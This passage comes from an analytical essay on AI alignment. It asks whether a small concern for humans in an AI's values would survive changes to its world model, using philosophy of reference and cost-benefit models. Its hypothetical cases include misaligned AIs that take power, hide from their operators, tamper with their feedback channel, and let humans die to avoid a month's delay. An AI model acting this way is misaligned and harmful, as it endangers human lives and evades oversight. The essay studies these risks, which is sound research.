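Yudkowsky answered that he still valued continuity, but had attached the value to patterns and causal connections once the particle version turned out to be nonsense. Dai thought people might value several kinds of continuity, so attaching their concern to one could mean abandoning another. Both accepted the physics but disagreed about whether a value had been kept in a new form or lost, and Yudkowsky's report of his own values didn't settle it. An outside observer of an AI would have at least as much trouble telling whether it had kept a value or lost it.

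Another participant, Tyrrell McAllister, suggested that it is better to ask whether a thing reduces to something physical than whether it appears in fundamental physics. Pain probably does reduce to something physical, however complicated the description, but the persistent identity of a particle doesn't, so one could consistently keep caring about pain and stop caring about particle identity. Dai accepted the distinction but thought that Yudkowsky had skipped a step, because showing that continuity can't mean "the same particles" doesn't show that it can't mean something else physical. He advised people to keep all their apparent values until they understand ontological crises better, because someone who wrongly discards a value and lives without it for long enough may never recover it.

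### A term the AI would not miss

An AI could conclude by respectable reasoning that "human" refers to nothing real. In *Against Parthood*, Sider (2013) defends the view that nothing with parts exists, though he softens it a little by the end. On this view there are no persons, planets, tables or telephones. The view is only about what exists, but an AI that adopted it and also held that only real things can matter would have to treat the term for humans in its utility function as a constant.

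If the AI dropped its term for humans because they are made of parts, it would have to drop most of its other terms too, since paperclips and computers also have parts. An AI that gave up on humans but went on making paperclips would be a selective nihilist. The rule that let it keep valuing paperclips, perhaps that particles arranged as a paperclip count as one, would also let it keep valuing humans. This seems to be the best reason to think a weak term would survive. If the AI applies one rule to all its values, as it would with de Blanc's method, the human term is as safe as the others, whatever its weight.

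McAllister's test would still allow some exceptions. If the AI's concept of a human included something that reduces to nothing, such as a soul, the AI could consistently drop humans and keep paperclips. But it would first have to take the step Dai skipped and check that "human" has no other physical meaning. For living people it plainly has several, since the AI can find their bodies and brains. Concluding outright that humans don't exist therefore looks like a mistake that a careful AI would avoid.

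The argument doesn't mention that *H* has a weight of only a millionth, which might make the AI less careful about repairing it. An agent with only one goal, such as Dai's coin collector, can't do anything if that goal stops making sense until somebody repairs it. If the same thing happens to *H*, and the AI computes *U* from an explicit formula, the whole sum is undefined, and the AI can't rank plans for calculating digits either. It then urgently needs to repair the formula, but almost entirely for the sake of *D*, and any number in place of *H* will let it get back to work. It can set *H* to zero everywhere without any thought, but rebinding *H* takes at least some. Whether the AI would do the extra work depends on how the resources required compare with a millionth of everything it has.

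An AI that learned its values from data may have no formula to break, so there may be no error to notice. In Yudkowsky's example, people who picture moving particles feel no warmth, because their feelings respond to the old way of representing heat. An AI's concern for humans might likewise respond to its old representation of a person and not to the new one. An AI that is capable and reflective enough may see that both representations describe the same thing and reconnect the concern. But its world model could change before it reaches that point, and it might lose the concern without deciding to. This danger seems greater for a weak concern. If an AI stopped wanting the thing that took up nearly all its effort, its behaviour would change at once, but losing a concern that took up a millionth of its effort might affect only rare decisions.

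The AI would not regret the loss either. Once *H* is constant, it judges its own history by *D*, and by that measure the redesign went well. Only its earlier self had a reason to object. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow argue that an ordinary person who could learn the truth about moral nihilism probably shouldn't, given what ordinary people prefer. Their case concerns the discovery that nothing is valuable, rather than the disappearance of one valued object, but in both cases the agent has to weigh the loss beforehand, while its old preferences still count. An AI that wanted to protect its weak term would have to plan for the translation before it replaced its world model.

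The strong term could lose its object instead. A reader of Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* described a believer who puts God's displeasure above everything else. The believer's other preferences make almost no difference, because an action nearly always has some small chance of pleasing or displeasing God. If God drops out of the believer's world model, the other preferences decide everything. New physics probably wouldn't remove the digits of pi from an AI's world model, but the AI's main goal might be something less robust, such as the approval of a supervisor that its new model no longer represents. *D* would then be constant, and even a weight of a trillionth on *H* would determine every choice. The AI would devote all its resources to humans, or to whatever it now took "humans" to mean.

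## What would "human" refer to in the new world model?

An AI that keeps its term for humans still has to find the term's *referent*, the thing in the world that the term picks out. Philosophers have long disagreed about how words get their referents. Their theories were mostly about people talking to each other, and an AI doesn't have to follow them. But it could use each theory as a search procedure, and for "human" these procedures don't always find the same things.

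### Descriptions, samples and natural kinds

On the descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits a certain description. If the AI's old concept of a human amounted to "an upright animal that talks, makes tools and raises its young for many years", the AI would search its new model for whatever fits that description. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) develops a version of this account for scientific theories, in which a theory defines its terms by the roles they play. If "temperature" means the quantity that determines which way heat flows, and a new theory shows that a certain statistical quantity does this, it follows logically that this quantity is temperature. Lewis concluded that scientists don't always have to posit a separate bridge law to connect the old theory's terms to the new one's, and that reducing an old theory to a new one is sometimes unavoidable.

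If he is right, the AI could deduce what humans are. The deduction works best when exactly one kind of thing fits the description of humans, but several kinds might fit, including some that the AI could build. The description might also wrongly include something, such as an immortal soul, so that nothing fits it exactly. Defenders of the account usually reply that "human" then refers to whatever fits closely enough, but the AI would have to decide how close is enough.

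On the causal account, due to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, somebody names a thing or a substance they are in contact with, and from then on the name refers to that thing, or to everything of the same kind, whatever speakers believe about it. Putnam's best-known argument for this, retold in Norton's *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017), uses an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It looks just like Earth, but the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H₂O but XYZ, a different substance that seems the same in ordinary circumstances. Putnam argued that their word and ours have different meanings. Ours referred to H₂O even before anyone knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what our ancestors were drinking.

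The causal account seems good for living people. Even if the AI's old description of humans was full of errors, "human" would refer to the kind of thing that the people behind its training data were. Something that only looked and talked like a person would not be human, just as XYZ is not water. But a sample belongs to many kinds at once. As Norton points out, somebody who says "cat" and points at a furry object might be naming cats, furry things, four-legged things or all living things, so a description has to narrow down the choice. This problem is worse for an AI, because it learned about people from text, photographs and recordings. "The same kind as whatever produced these" could mean a species, a sort of mind or a sort of author.

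Lewis later proposed choosing between candidates that fit equally well by how *natural* they are, meaning how far their members share real similarities. On his view, a term refers to the most natural candidate that fits the way people use it. Everything anyone has said about humans so far would also fit "humans born before 2100", but "humans" is the more natural candidate because the date makes no difference to what a person is like. This criterion rules out many bizarre translations, but it could also move the concept away from people. An AI might find that its best model has a clear boundary around all minds that use language, and only a minor one around a particular species of primate. It would then have some reason to think that "human" had always referred to the wider group.

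Norton thinks that the choice between these accounts matters less than how crowded the space of possible referents is. If a bag of coins that are each about 5 grams weighs 51 grams, it holds 10 coins, because the count must be a whole number. The measurement is slightly wrong, but the nearest other answer is too far away for the error to matter. Similarly, Jews, Christians and Muslims disagree about what happened in Jerusalem and still refer to the same city. In a crowded space, such as the set of all fractions, the slightest error picks out something else. Norton adds that Twin Earth baffles people who know some chemistry, because no other combination of elements could behave so much like water.

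Neanderthals are extinct and chimpanzees are very different from us, so at present even a sloppy concept of "human" picks out humans. But this depends on what happens to exist, which a powerful AI could change. Known physics doesn't rule out near-humans the way chemistry rules out XYZ. An AI that could edit genomes freely, or run minds as software, could fill the gap between humans and everything else with intermediate cases. Small differences between translations of the concept would then matter a great deal.

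### Newton's two masses

Sometimes there may be no right answer to find. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field discussed what Newtonian physicists had referred to by "mass". They believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. A body's *proper mass*, *m*, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by the velocity gives the wrong momentum. Its *relativistic mass*,

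*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

gives the right momentum but depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. At 60% of the speed of light *M* is 25% larger than *m*. At the speed of an airliner the difference is about one part in three trillion, so no Newtonian ever had a reason to say which quantity he meant.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that "mass" as Newtonians used it *partially refers* to each quantity, and that no fact determines which of them it really meant. The physicist Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, argues that modern relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian *m*, which doesn't vary with velocity. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, replies that mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and that this resistance increases with speed. Most physicists now use the word as Okun recommends, but they adopted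 that convention after Einstein, so it can't show what people meant by "mass" before him.

Norton answers that both theories refer to a single property, since they assign the same mass to the moon and use it in the same equations up to tiny errors. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, similarly proposes that an old term refers if its supposed referent can be specified within the range where the old theory was accurate. These proposals explain why Newtonians were talking about something, but they don't obviously help to choose between *m* and *M*, because the two are practically equal within that range.

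The old value leaves open several ways of fixing its referent, and which of these *readings* an agent uses can matter to its goal. If it wants a ball to have more mass, it must add material on one reading, but on the other it could just throw the ball faster. If Field is right, learning more physics won't settle which reading to use. The agent could pick one, or hedge by dividing the weight it gives the value between them.

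"Human" has at least two readings, the organism and the mind. For the AI's whole history, nearly everything that satisfied one has satisfied the other. Suppose it gives each reading half the weight of its term:

*H* = ½ × *H*(organisms) + ½ × *H*(minds)

A living person is both an organism and a mind, and so fits both readings of "human". An AI that hedged between the readings would therefore prefer living people to anything that fit only one, if both required the same resources. But the resources required could differ, and an AI that picked one reading would have no such preference.

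### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond maker that learns nuclear physics meets a related problem. Suppose it has redefined "carbon" as nuclei with six protons. It then notices that most of these nuclei have six neutrons, but some have eight. Carbon-14, the heavier form, makes the same chemical bonds, so one could build a diamond from it. But it is radioactive, and half of the diamond would turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The old utility function contains nothing about neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether this object counts as a diamond.

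People face the same question about chimpanzees. If "person" is a basic category, something either is a person or isn't. Once we describe people by the parts of their brains and the abilities these produce, chimpanzees partly fit the description. They have many of the same brain areas in different sizes, and they can plan ahead but lack a language with grammar like ours. Scientists could settle every fact about chimpanzee brains without settling how much anyone should care about chimpanzees. But anyone who defines "person" in terms of brain parts is also deciding that, whether or not they notice.

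An AI that redefines "human" by its parts is making value judgements, even though it appears to be doing science. If it required language in order to exclude chimpanzees, it would also exclude human infants and some people with brain injuries.

### Ghosts, trees and translation that has to work

People mostly value things they infer and never observe directly, such as other people's happiness. Statisticians call these *latent* variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, and that this makes it hard even to define what would satisfy them. The inputs to his values are items in his world model. They can't be his own observations, because he wants strangers he'll never meet to be happy. They aren't the exact physical state of the world either, because people had values long before they had heard of quantum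 fields. Some items in his world model may not exist, and it is unclear, for example, how anyone could help a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

Wentworth asks what in the world, or in another world model, corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "corresponds" means. De Blanc's map is one proposal. Ghosts probably correspond to nothing. Trees are a more hopeful case, since even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern they share and learn about other trees by examining one. Depression is somewhere in between. Many psychologists think that symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep keep each other going, although people talk as if a hidden condition caused them. A detailed model of how the symptoms affect each other might predict patients very well without containing a single item called depression.

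*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when translation has to work. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*. Once you know Λ, learning about *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂:

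P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*, which means that you can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Their standard example is a container of gas in equilibrium. Two separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring either one. Once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything more about one portion from the positions and speeds of the molecules in the other.

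If Λ is natural, any latent variable of Bob's that also satisfies mediation determines it. Λ can be worked out from either part, so it is information the two parts share. Bob's variable must carry all the shared information, or the parts would still be correlated after he took it into account. The theorem's converse also holds. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice therefore has a guarantee that covers all his choices only if her Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is redundancy.

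Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem allows for error. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and noting whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. The two batches nearly always agree. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

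Alice can stand for the AI before its redesign, and Bob for the same AI afterwards. The heating system in the earlier example could keep its goal only if the temperature was a function of its new airflow numbers. For natural latents, such a function must exist.

"Human" may qualify as a natural latent if it refers to what humans in general are like, including their anatomy, their genome and roughly how they behave. A single person reveals much of this but not how people vary. Two large groups would each reveal nearly the same general facts, just as two batches of 500 rolls would each reveal nearly the same bias in a die. Mediation is less certain, because groups also share languages, trade and ancestors, and the latent variable would have to include those. A particular person may qualify as well. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever part of a system's state stays fixed while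 the rest becomes scrambled. A person's genome and oldest memories last for decades while their mood and posture change, so a model that explains how the person in 2030 resembles the person in 2060 has to include that lasting information.

So there is a fairly good case that a model which predicts people well will contain what is needed to find them. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that different AI models already converge on similar internal representations. But the guarantee holds only if the old and new models agree about the two parts of the world in question and the new one still explains how those parts are related. An AI that needed only digits of pi might stop modelling people in any detail, and then the theorem would no longer apply. Even where it applies, the AI has to work out the translating function, which may be complicated, and attach its old value to the result.

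### A shared concept with an open boundary

Two world models can share a perfect natural latent for what humans are typically like and still differ on whether an unusual case is human. Suppose both models describe people by the same average and standard deviation on some scale, and that the scores follow a bell curve. If the AI counts only people within three standard deviations of the average as human, it leaves out about 22 million of the eight billion people alive. With a limit of two standard deviations, it leaves out more than 350 million. The average and standard deviation don't determine which limit to use.

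Unfamiliar options make the gap wider. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have dreamed of and that human concepts would fit awkwardly at best. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the Ant Hill is a sacred concept that humans may not modify. They colonise other planets and prepare to protect the Earth from the ageing Sun, all for the ants' safety, but never take an ant into space or alter an ant hill. The ants are safe for good, but they miss everything that an altered ant hill would have made possible.

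In the next memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, though its members are divided, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would have to be very different from an ant. He expects such a council to end up relying on its own view of what is good for ants.

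People can learn physics and ants can't, so the ant analogy may exaggerate the distance. Conitzer considers this objection but isn't persuaded that humans can understand everything important. An AI with a weak concern for humans seems to face a real choice between the approaches in the two memoirs. It can freeze the old concept of "human" and keep people as they are, or use its own judgement to extend the concept to new cases. Freezing seems safer for people alive now, if the AI freezes the right concept.

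### Five forms of concern

"Some concern for humans" could mean several things. The AI might care about the particular people now alive, or only about the survival of the species. It might care about traits typical of humans, such as curiosity and humour. It might want weak agents in general to get what they want, and humans happen to be the ones it knows. Or it might follow a rule against killing people and take no other interest in them.

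A given change to the world model would affect each of these differently. An AI might stop treating bodies as basic items and describe them as arrangements of particles. It might come to describe minds as computations, which could run on a brain or on something else. It might also stop treating a person as one thing that lasts from birth to death, and instead describe a series of momentary states, linked by memory and causation to varying degrees, with no further fact about which states belong to the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar view of people as they are now.

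| Concern | Bodies become physics | Minds become computation | Identity over time becomes a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular living people | Easy. The AI can locate each body, though it must follow a pattern because the particles keep changing | Ambiguous. "This person" could mean the organism or the computation | Hard. The AI must decide which later states still count as this person |
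| The species | Easy. Genomes and lines of descent are physical patterns | Little change. A species is a population of organisms | Little change. A species outlasts its members anyway |
| Human-typical traits | Moderate. Very different physical systems could have the same trait | Easy, but anything with the traits counts | Little change. No particular individual has to last |
| Weak agents getting what they want | Hard. No known law picks out "agent" or "want" in physical terms | Easier, though companies and simple programs might count as agents | Moderate. The AI must decide whose later satisfaction fulfils an earlier wish |
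| A rule against killing | Moderate. Death is a gradual process with no exact moment | Ambiguous. Deleting a program might count as killing, and destroying a body might not | Hard. No sharp line separates ending a person from changing one |

No experiment has tested whether an AI's concern for humans survives such changes, so these verdicts rest on argument. They suggest that concern for particular living people, which would benefit those people most, is harder to translate than the other two kinds, because it depends on how the new world model represents both minds and identity. Concern for the species is the easiest to translate, but a few thousand people on an island would satisfy it. Concern for human traits is nearly as easy, but it need not protect any living human.

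The problem may be milder than it looks. Between lunch and dinner, an ordinary person keeps the same body, brain, memories and plans, so every serious theory of identity implies that they are the same person. The theories give different answers when somebody scans a brain, merges two minds or replaces a body. An AI that leaves people alone rarely has to choose between the theories. It could act on a concern whose scope is partly unsettled by aiming for outcomes that clearly fall within that scope, much as a guard can keep a diamond safe without deciding whether diamond dust is still a diamond. This rules out some outcomes that people might have liked, as it did for Conitzer's ants.

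A rule against killing would also protect people less than its wording suggests. An AI could take over all the world's farmland without breaking a narrow version of the rule. And with a weight of a millionth, the rule would only slightly discourage killing, so the AI would break it whenever killing was useful enough.

A different strength of concern for weak agents is that, once the AI has decided that living people count, it doesn't need its own definition of a good human life, because people's wishes supply one. The danger is in deciding who else counts. A bacterium swims towards sugar rather as if it wanted it, and bacteria vastly outnumber people. If the AI counted each bacterium as much as each person, very little of its already small concern would go to humans.

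### Could the AI ask its makers?

An AI that wasn't sure what "human" meant could ask its makers, who presumably had something in mind, but only if it could still identify them. Its concept of a maker comes from the same old world model as its concept of a human. If its goals describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't find anyone to ask until it translates "maker" into the new model. If it is unsure how to do that, it can't ask its makers for help, because it doesn't yet know what in the new model corresponds to them.

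The AI could avoid the regress by sending its question through a particular channel and trusting the reply, without any concept of who is replying. But that goal is again defined over inputs, so the AI could satisfy it by tampering with the channel. It could instead look for whatever caused it to exist, which any good model of its history should contain. But that history includes investors, chip factories and the millions of people who wrote its training data, so the AI needs a description to choose among them, as the person pointing at a cat did. The best option may be to ask before switching models, while the old concept of a maker still works. This requires the AI to anticipate the question, which is harder if its concepts drift through many small changes in encoding.

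In practice the regress may not go very deep. "Maker" only has to be accurate enough to get the question to the right office. If it reaches the wrong engineer, she can correct the mistake by passing it on, which isn't possible with a mistake about "human".

It is less clear that the makers could answer. Imagine a robot surgeon that offers to cure a dog by rebuilding it as its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirrored dog could not live on any food on Earth. An owner who didn't know this would see no reason to refuse. Moving or turning a dog is an equally simple geometrical operation, and it is harmless. The surgeon would already have to know a good deal about what people want for their dogs to see that it should ask before mirroring one but needn't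 ask before moving or turning it.

The makers don't have to understand every option. A patient can reasonably trust a good psychiatrist to judge his depression better than he can, and makers might come to trust an AI's judgement of what matters to them in the same way. A reader's comment on *The Pointers Problem* suggests that the AI should learn how people, on reflection, think they ought to revise their concepts when the world turns out to be different from what they believed. On this view, no outsider should impose a general method for translating values, because the right translation depends on the preferences of the agent who holds them.

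In the commenter's case, the AI is helping humans with their own values. When an AI translates its own weak concern for humans, the result depends on the AI's preferences. If it values whatever its makers meant by "human", it has a reason to ask them and accept their answer. But a concern that emerged from training might be attached to the AI's own concept of a human, which its makers never wrote down and may not share. The AI would then learn from their answer what they had hoped for, but it might not care whether its translation matched.

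## Would a low weight buy a careful translation or a careless one?

How careful an AI would be with a concern that makes up a trillionth of what it wants depends on how much of its resources careful thought would take, compared with a trillionth of everything it has. People seldom think hard about things they barely care about, but they have little attention to spare. An AI that commanded a star would have a great deal, so it might think carefully even about a concern this weak.

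### What study is worth

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes the comparison explicit. Suppose the AI's utility is

*U* = *A* + *wH*

where *A* measures its success at its main goals, *H* measures how well humans do, and *w* is the weight of the human term. Both *A* and *H* run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that *A* is proportional to the resources the AI puts into its main goals, so that spending a share *c* of everything it will ever have on something else lowers *A* by *c*.

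The AI has a first guess at what "human" refers to in its new world model. It can act on the guess or study the question first. Let *p* be the probability that study changes what it does, and let Δ be the amount of *H* it would lose by acting on the wrong reading. Study then raises its expected utility by *p* × *w* × Δ, and is worth the cost if

*p* · *w* · Δ > *c*

Economists call the left-hand side the value of information. By this measure, information that can't change the decision is worth nothing.

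With a weight of 10⁻¹², a *p* of 0.1 and a Δ of 0.5, the AI should be willing to spend up to 5×10⁻¹⁴ of its resources on study, or one part in twenty trillion. If it has the Sun's whole output for a billion years, that share is about 6×10²⁹ joules, enough to supply humanity at its present rate of energy use for roughly a billion years.

This would allow a lot of thinking. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) uses estimates of 10⁴² operations per second for computers built around a star and 10¹⁷ for a human brain. On those figures, the AI could put the equivalent of 500 billion brains to work on the meaning of "human" for the entire billion years. If studying the question had only a one-in-a-million chance of changing its choice, the AI could still justify using the equivalent of five million brains.

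### Paying in time

Thinking also takes time, and an AI that does nothing else while it thinks permanently loses resources. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach for one that leaves next year. Suppose, as a round number, that each year of delay loses the AI 10⁻¹⁰ of everything it could ever reach. The budget of 5×10⁻¹⁴ then allows only about four hours of delay.

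The real rate seems to be close to that. An entry on astronomical waste on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reasons that the cosmos has existed for about 10 billion years, so one shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. Geometry gives a slightly higher figure. Travelling at almost the speed of light, a spacecraft could reach anything that is now within about 16.5 billion light years, and this limit shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

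3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

At that rate, the longest delay the AI would accept is just under two and a half hours. The table shows how this changes with the weight. Its last column gives the longest delay the AI would accept to raise *H* from 0 to 1.

| Weight of the human term | Delay worth accepting for study | Delay worth accepting to save humans |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 275 years | 5,500 years |
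| A billionth | 100 days | 5.5 years |
| A trillionth | 2.4 hours | 2 days |

Two and a half hours could be plenty. If the AI ran a million copies of itself, each thinking at a human pace, they would do about 1,200 working years of thinking in that time. But the time would be too short for anything that has to happen at the speed of the outside world, such as interviewing people or watching a child grow up.

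Much of the study needn't delay anything, though. The AI can build and launch spacecraft while a small part of its computing power works on the meaning of "human", and then the study takes only energy, of which the AI has plenty. Study causes delay only when the next step depends on the answer. The AI can launch a probe towards another galaxy without the answer, but needs it before covering the Earth with factories. Even then, it might be able to start on Mercury and come back to the Earth later.

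### When the answer makes no difference

The model so far leaves out the cost of acting on the answer. If the correct reading requires the AI to give up an extra share *k* of its resources, learning it brings a gain of *w*Δ − *k*, and study is worthwhile only if

*p* · (*w*Δ − *k*) > *c*

The left-hand side can easily be negative. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which roughly estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, treats delay as the main thing an AI would sacrifice to keep people physically alive. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck people's habitat, and avoiding this would probably delay the growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At the rate above, a month's delay would lose the AI 1.5×10⁻¹¹ of its resources. That is well under a billionth, as the *Notes* say, but 15 times the most that a weight of a trillionth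 could justify.

On these figures, an AI with a weight of a trillionth would let people die if sparing them slowed it down by a month, however well it understood the word "human". It would also have no reason to find out what the word meant, unless something that took fewer resources to keep than a living person might also count. If the slowdown were only a day, the AI would spare them. An AI with a weight of a billionth would accept even the month, so studying what "human" means would be worthwhile.

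### Ways a rich agent could still be careless

The model measures the computing power used to study what "human" means as a share of all the resources the AI will ever have. But the AI redesigns its world model long before it owns a star, perhaps while it runs on rented chips, and it can't use computing power it doesn't have yet. Whatever it uses for this study is unavailable for growth. If we count this as delay, diverting 1% of its computing power for ten days sets it back by about 2.4 hours, which a weight of a trillionth can just about justify.

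The study budget leaves less room for risk. Suppose the diversion lowers the AI's chance of reaching the stars by one in ten trillion. The expected loss is 10⁻¹³, twice the study budget. An AI that was racing a rival, or hiding from its operators, could easily conclude that it had no attention to spare. The *Notes* list competition between AIs that fail to coordinate as one reason a small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough. Impatience is another. If the AI wanted its main goals achieved soon, and so counted a month's delay as a loss of one part in a million, the budget would shrink from hours to about an eighth of a second.

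An argument of Bostrom's suggests that even a low weight could get a careful translation. Bostrom calculates that, for someone who wants to maximize value over the whole future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An AI with equally long-range goals should also put safety well ahead of speed. If it is already pausing for a month to make sure its main goals survive the redesign, it can study the human term in the same month without further delay. Some of the work would serve both purposes, since De Blanc's translation map, for instance, doesn't depend on the weights. But a general method wouldn't settle questions specific to humans, such as whether the concern is for organisms or minds.

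A careless first guess does little harm if the AI can correct it later, when thinking takes up almost none of its resources. That requires both the old concept and the people to survive until then. Keeping the concept takes little storage. A trillion learned numbers, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. An AI would lose the concept mostly by oversight, which is easy to imagine if its concepts change in many small steps. Suppose each of a thousand redesigns preserves 99.9% of what mattered in the old concept. If the losses compound, only 37% is left at the end. Yet at each step Δ is just 0.001, which justifies about 17 seconds of delay. An AI that compared each version only with the one before would never find a loss worth investigating. To notice the total loss, it would have to foresee the whole series and keep comparing new versions with the original.

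The people are harder to preserve, because they are in the most danger when the AI's industry starts to spread across the Earth. The AI has the fewest resources then, so it might have to make its one irreversible decision with the least computing power it will ever have. An AI that was unsure what counted as human could protect everything that might count and decide later. That is a good policy if the AI's concern for humans justifies the delay, but a weight of a trillionth justifies a delay of two days at the very most.

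### A share of everything, or a fixed price?

The model also assumes that the AI values its resources proportionally, as shares of the total. A reader commenting on the *Notes* objects to moving from "slight caring" to a slight percentage of resources. Suppose preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. The AI would still lose a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. The author replies that a small motivation, as the term is used in the *Notes*, is a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of whatever the AI turns out to own.

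Both kinds of concern are possible, and the difference matters when an AI revises its world model, because it may learn that the world is larger than it thought. Suppose the AI values the good of humans as much as a thousandth of one star, and then learns that it can reach 10²² stars. It values humans as much as before, but their share of what is at stake has fallen to 10⁻²⁵, which justifies less than a billionth of a second of delay. So a concern of fixed size could be translated perfectly into the new world model and still stop influencing what the AI does.

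Diminishing returns help humans. If each doubling of the AI's resources advanced its main goals equally, over the roughly 73 doublings from one star to 10²² stars, the last small share of resources would be worth about a fiftieth of what the model assumes, and the two and a half hours would become five days. If the AI could finish its main goal, such as computing the first 10³⁰ digits of pi, that goal would give it no use for the remaining resources, and even the weakest concern for humans would determine what happened to them.

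The AI might also never translate its concern for humans at all. The *Notes* point out that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing a tiny priority that is unrelated to the rest of their work, even when it would take little effort. An AI running a vast industrial project might do better, but it might also have a billion other weak concerns to translate. It would then want one quick procedure for all of them, and its concern for humans would get no more individual attention than the rest. The *Notes* guess that there is around a 20% chance that a small motive exists but fails for reasons such as these. The commenter with the peaches thinks this is backwards, because small motives should fail by default unless something in the AI's values makes them count.

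### Does it cost more to consider humans than to spare them?

In a forum debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind, one commenter argued that an AI would neglect people to save computing power. Just working out how much sunlight to leave them would probably take more resources than the sunlight was worth. Anything the AI did for them would also use resources continually, and would take the largest share at the start, while the AI was still small.

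An AI would use far less energy considering whether to take the Earth's sunlight than it would give up by leaving that light alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives the Earth's share of the Sun's light as about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰. He compares asking an AI to leave a gap for the Earth in a shell of solar collectors to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault would say no, and Yudkowsky expects the AI to do the same. But the Earth's share is still 1.7×10¹⁷ watts, almost 9,000 times the power humanity uses. If an AI spent a year on the question, using as much power as all of humanity, it would use about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in one hour.

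The AI also wouldn't have to start from nothing. Until it is secure, people own the power stations and can switch off its computers, so it has to predict people's behavior well for its own purposes. By the time it decides what to do with them, it will already have done most of the modelling.

The commenter's better argument is that problems usually get harder as they gain more parts, so an AI that had to allow for humans everywhere would lose shortcuts in all its calculations, down to the design of its hardware. A double pendulum, for example, is far less predictable than a single one. This is true when the parts interact, but the AI could put a boundary around the Earth and plan everything outside it as if humans didn't exist. *A* would then depend only on what happened outside the boundary and *H* only on what happened inside, and the two problems would share a single number, the amount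 of resources left inside.

A boundary isn't possible at first, when the AI's computers and factories stand among people's homes. The complexity is real then, and it adds to the other early pressures towards carelessness. Later, the resources needed to consider humans could matter only to an AI with an extremely small concern for them. A gigawatt-hour of computing is about 3×10⁻³¹ of the Sun's output over a billion years. With the same *p* and Δ as before, any weight above 6×10⁻³⁰ would justify using that much.

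An AI that found the question too trivial to think about would do whatever was simplest, which wouldn't necessarily kill people. Unfortunately, if it were building a shell around the sun, the simplest design would probably have no gap to let sunlight reach Earth.

### When more thought doesn't help

All these figures assume that there is a correct reading the AI could find by studying the question, and often there is. The AI can find out which structures in its new model correspond to human bodies. If it has kept its old network, it can run a billion test cases through that network and record how it classifies infants, people in comas or characters in films. Such facts could well change the AI's choice, so *p* is above zero.

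But study needs a standard of correctness, and the old network is an awkward one. A program trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a teapot as one or the other, even though neither label is right. The old network would likewise return some number for a half-edited human genome or a mind running as software. The AI has to decide whether that number is part of what it values or an accident of training. If it accepts every output, it preserves all the network's mistakes. To identify those mistakes, it needs another standard, which the old value may not provide.

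When the old value leaves several readings open, as "mass" did in Newton's physics, all the evidence fits each reading. An AI evenly divided between the readings "organisms" and "minds" will still be evenly divided after its 500 billion brains have finished studying the question. Study cannot change its choice, so *p* is zero and the study is worth nothing, whether the weight is a trillionth or a half.

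*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains several such examples. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It might let their values develop but steer how they do. Or it might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. As with chimpanzees, more facts about nematodes wouldn't settle whether they count as people.

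### Something even better nearby

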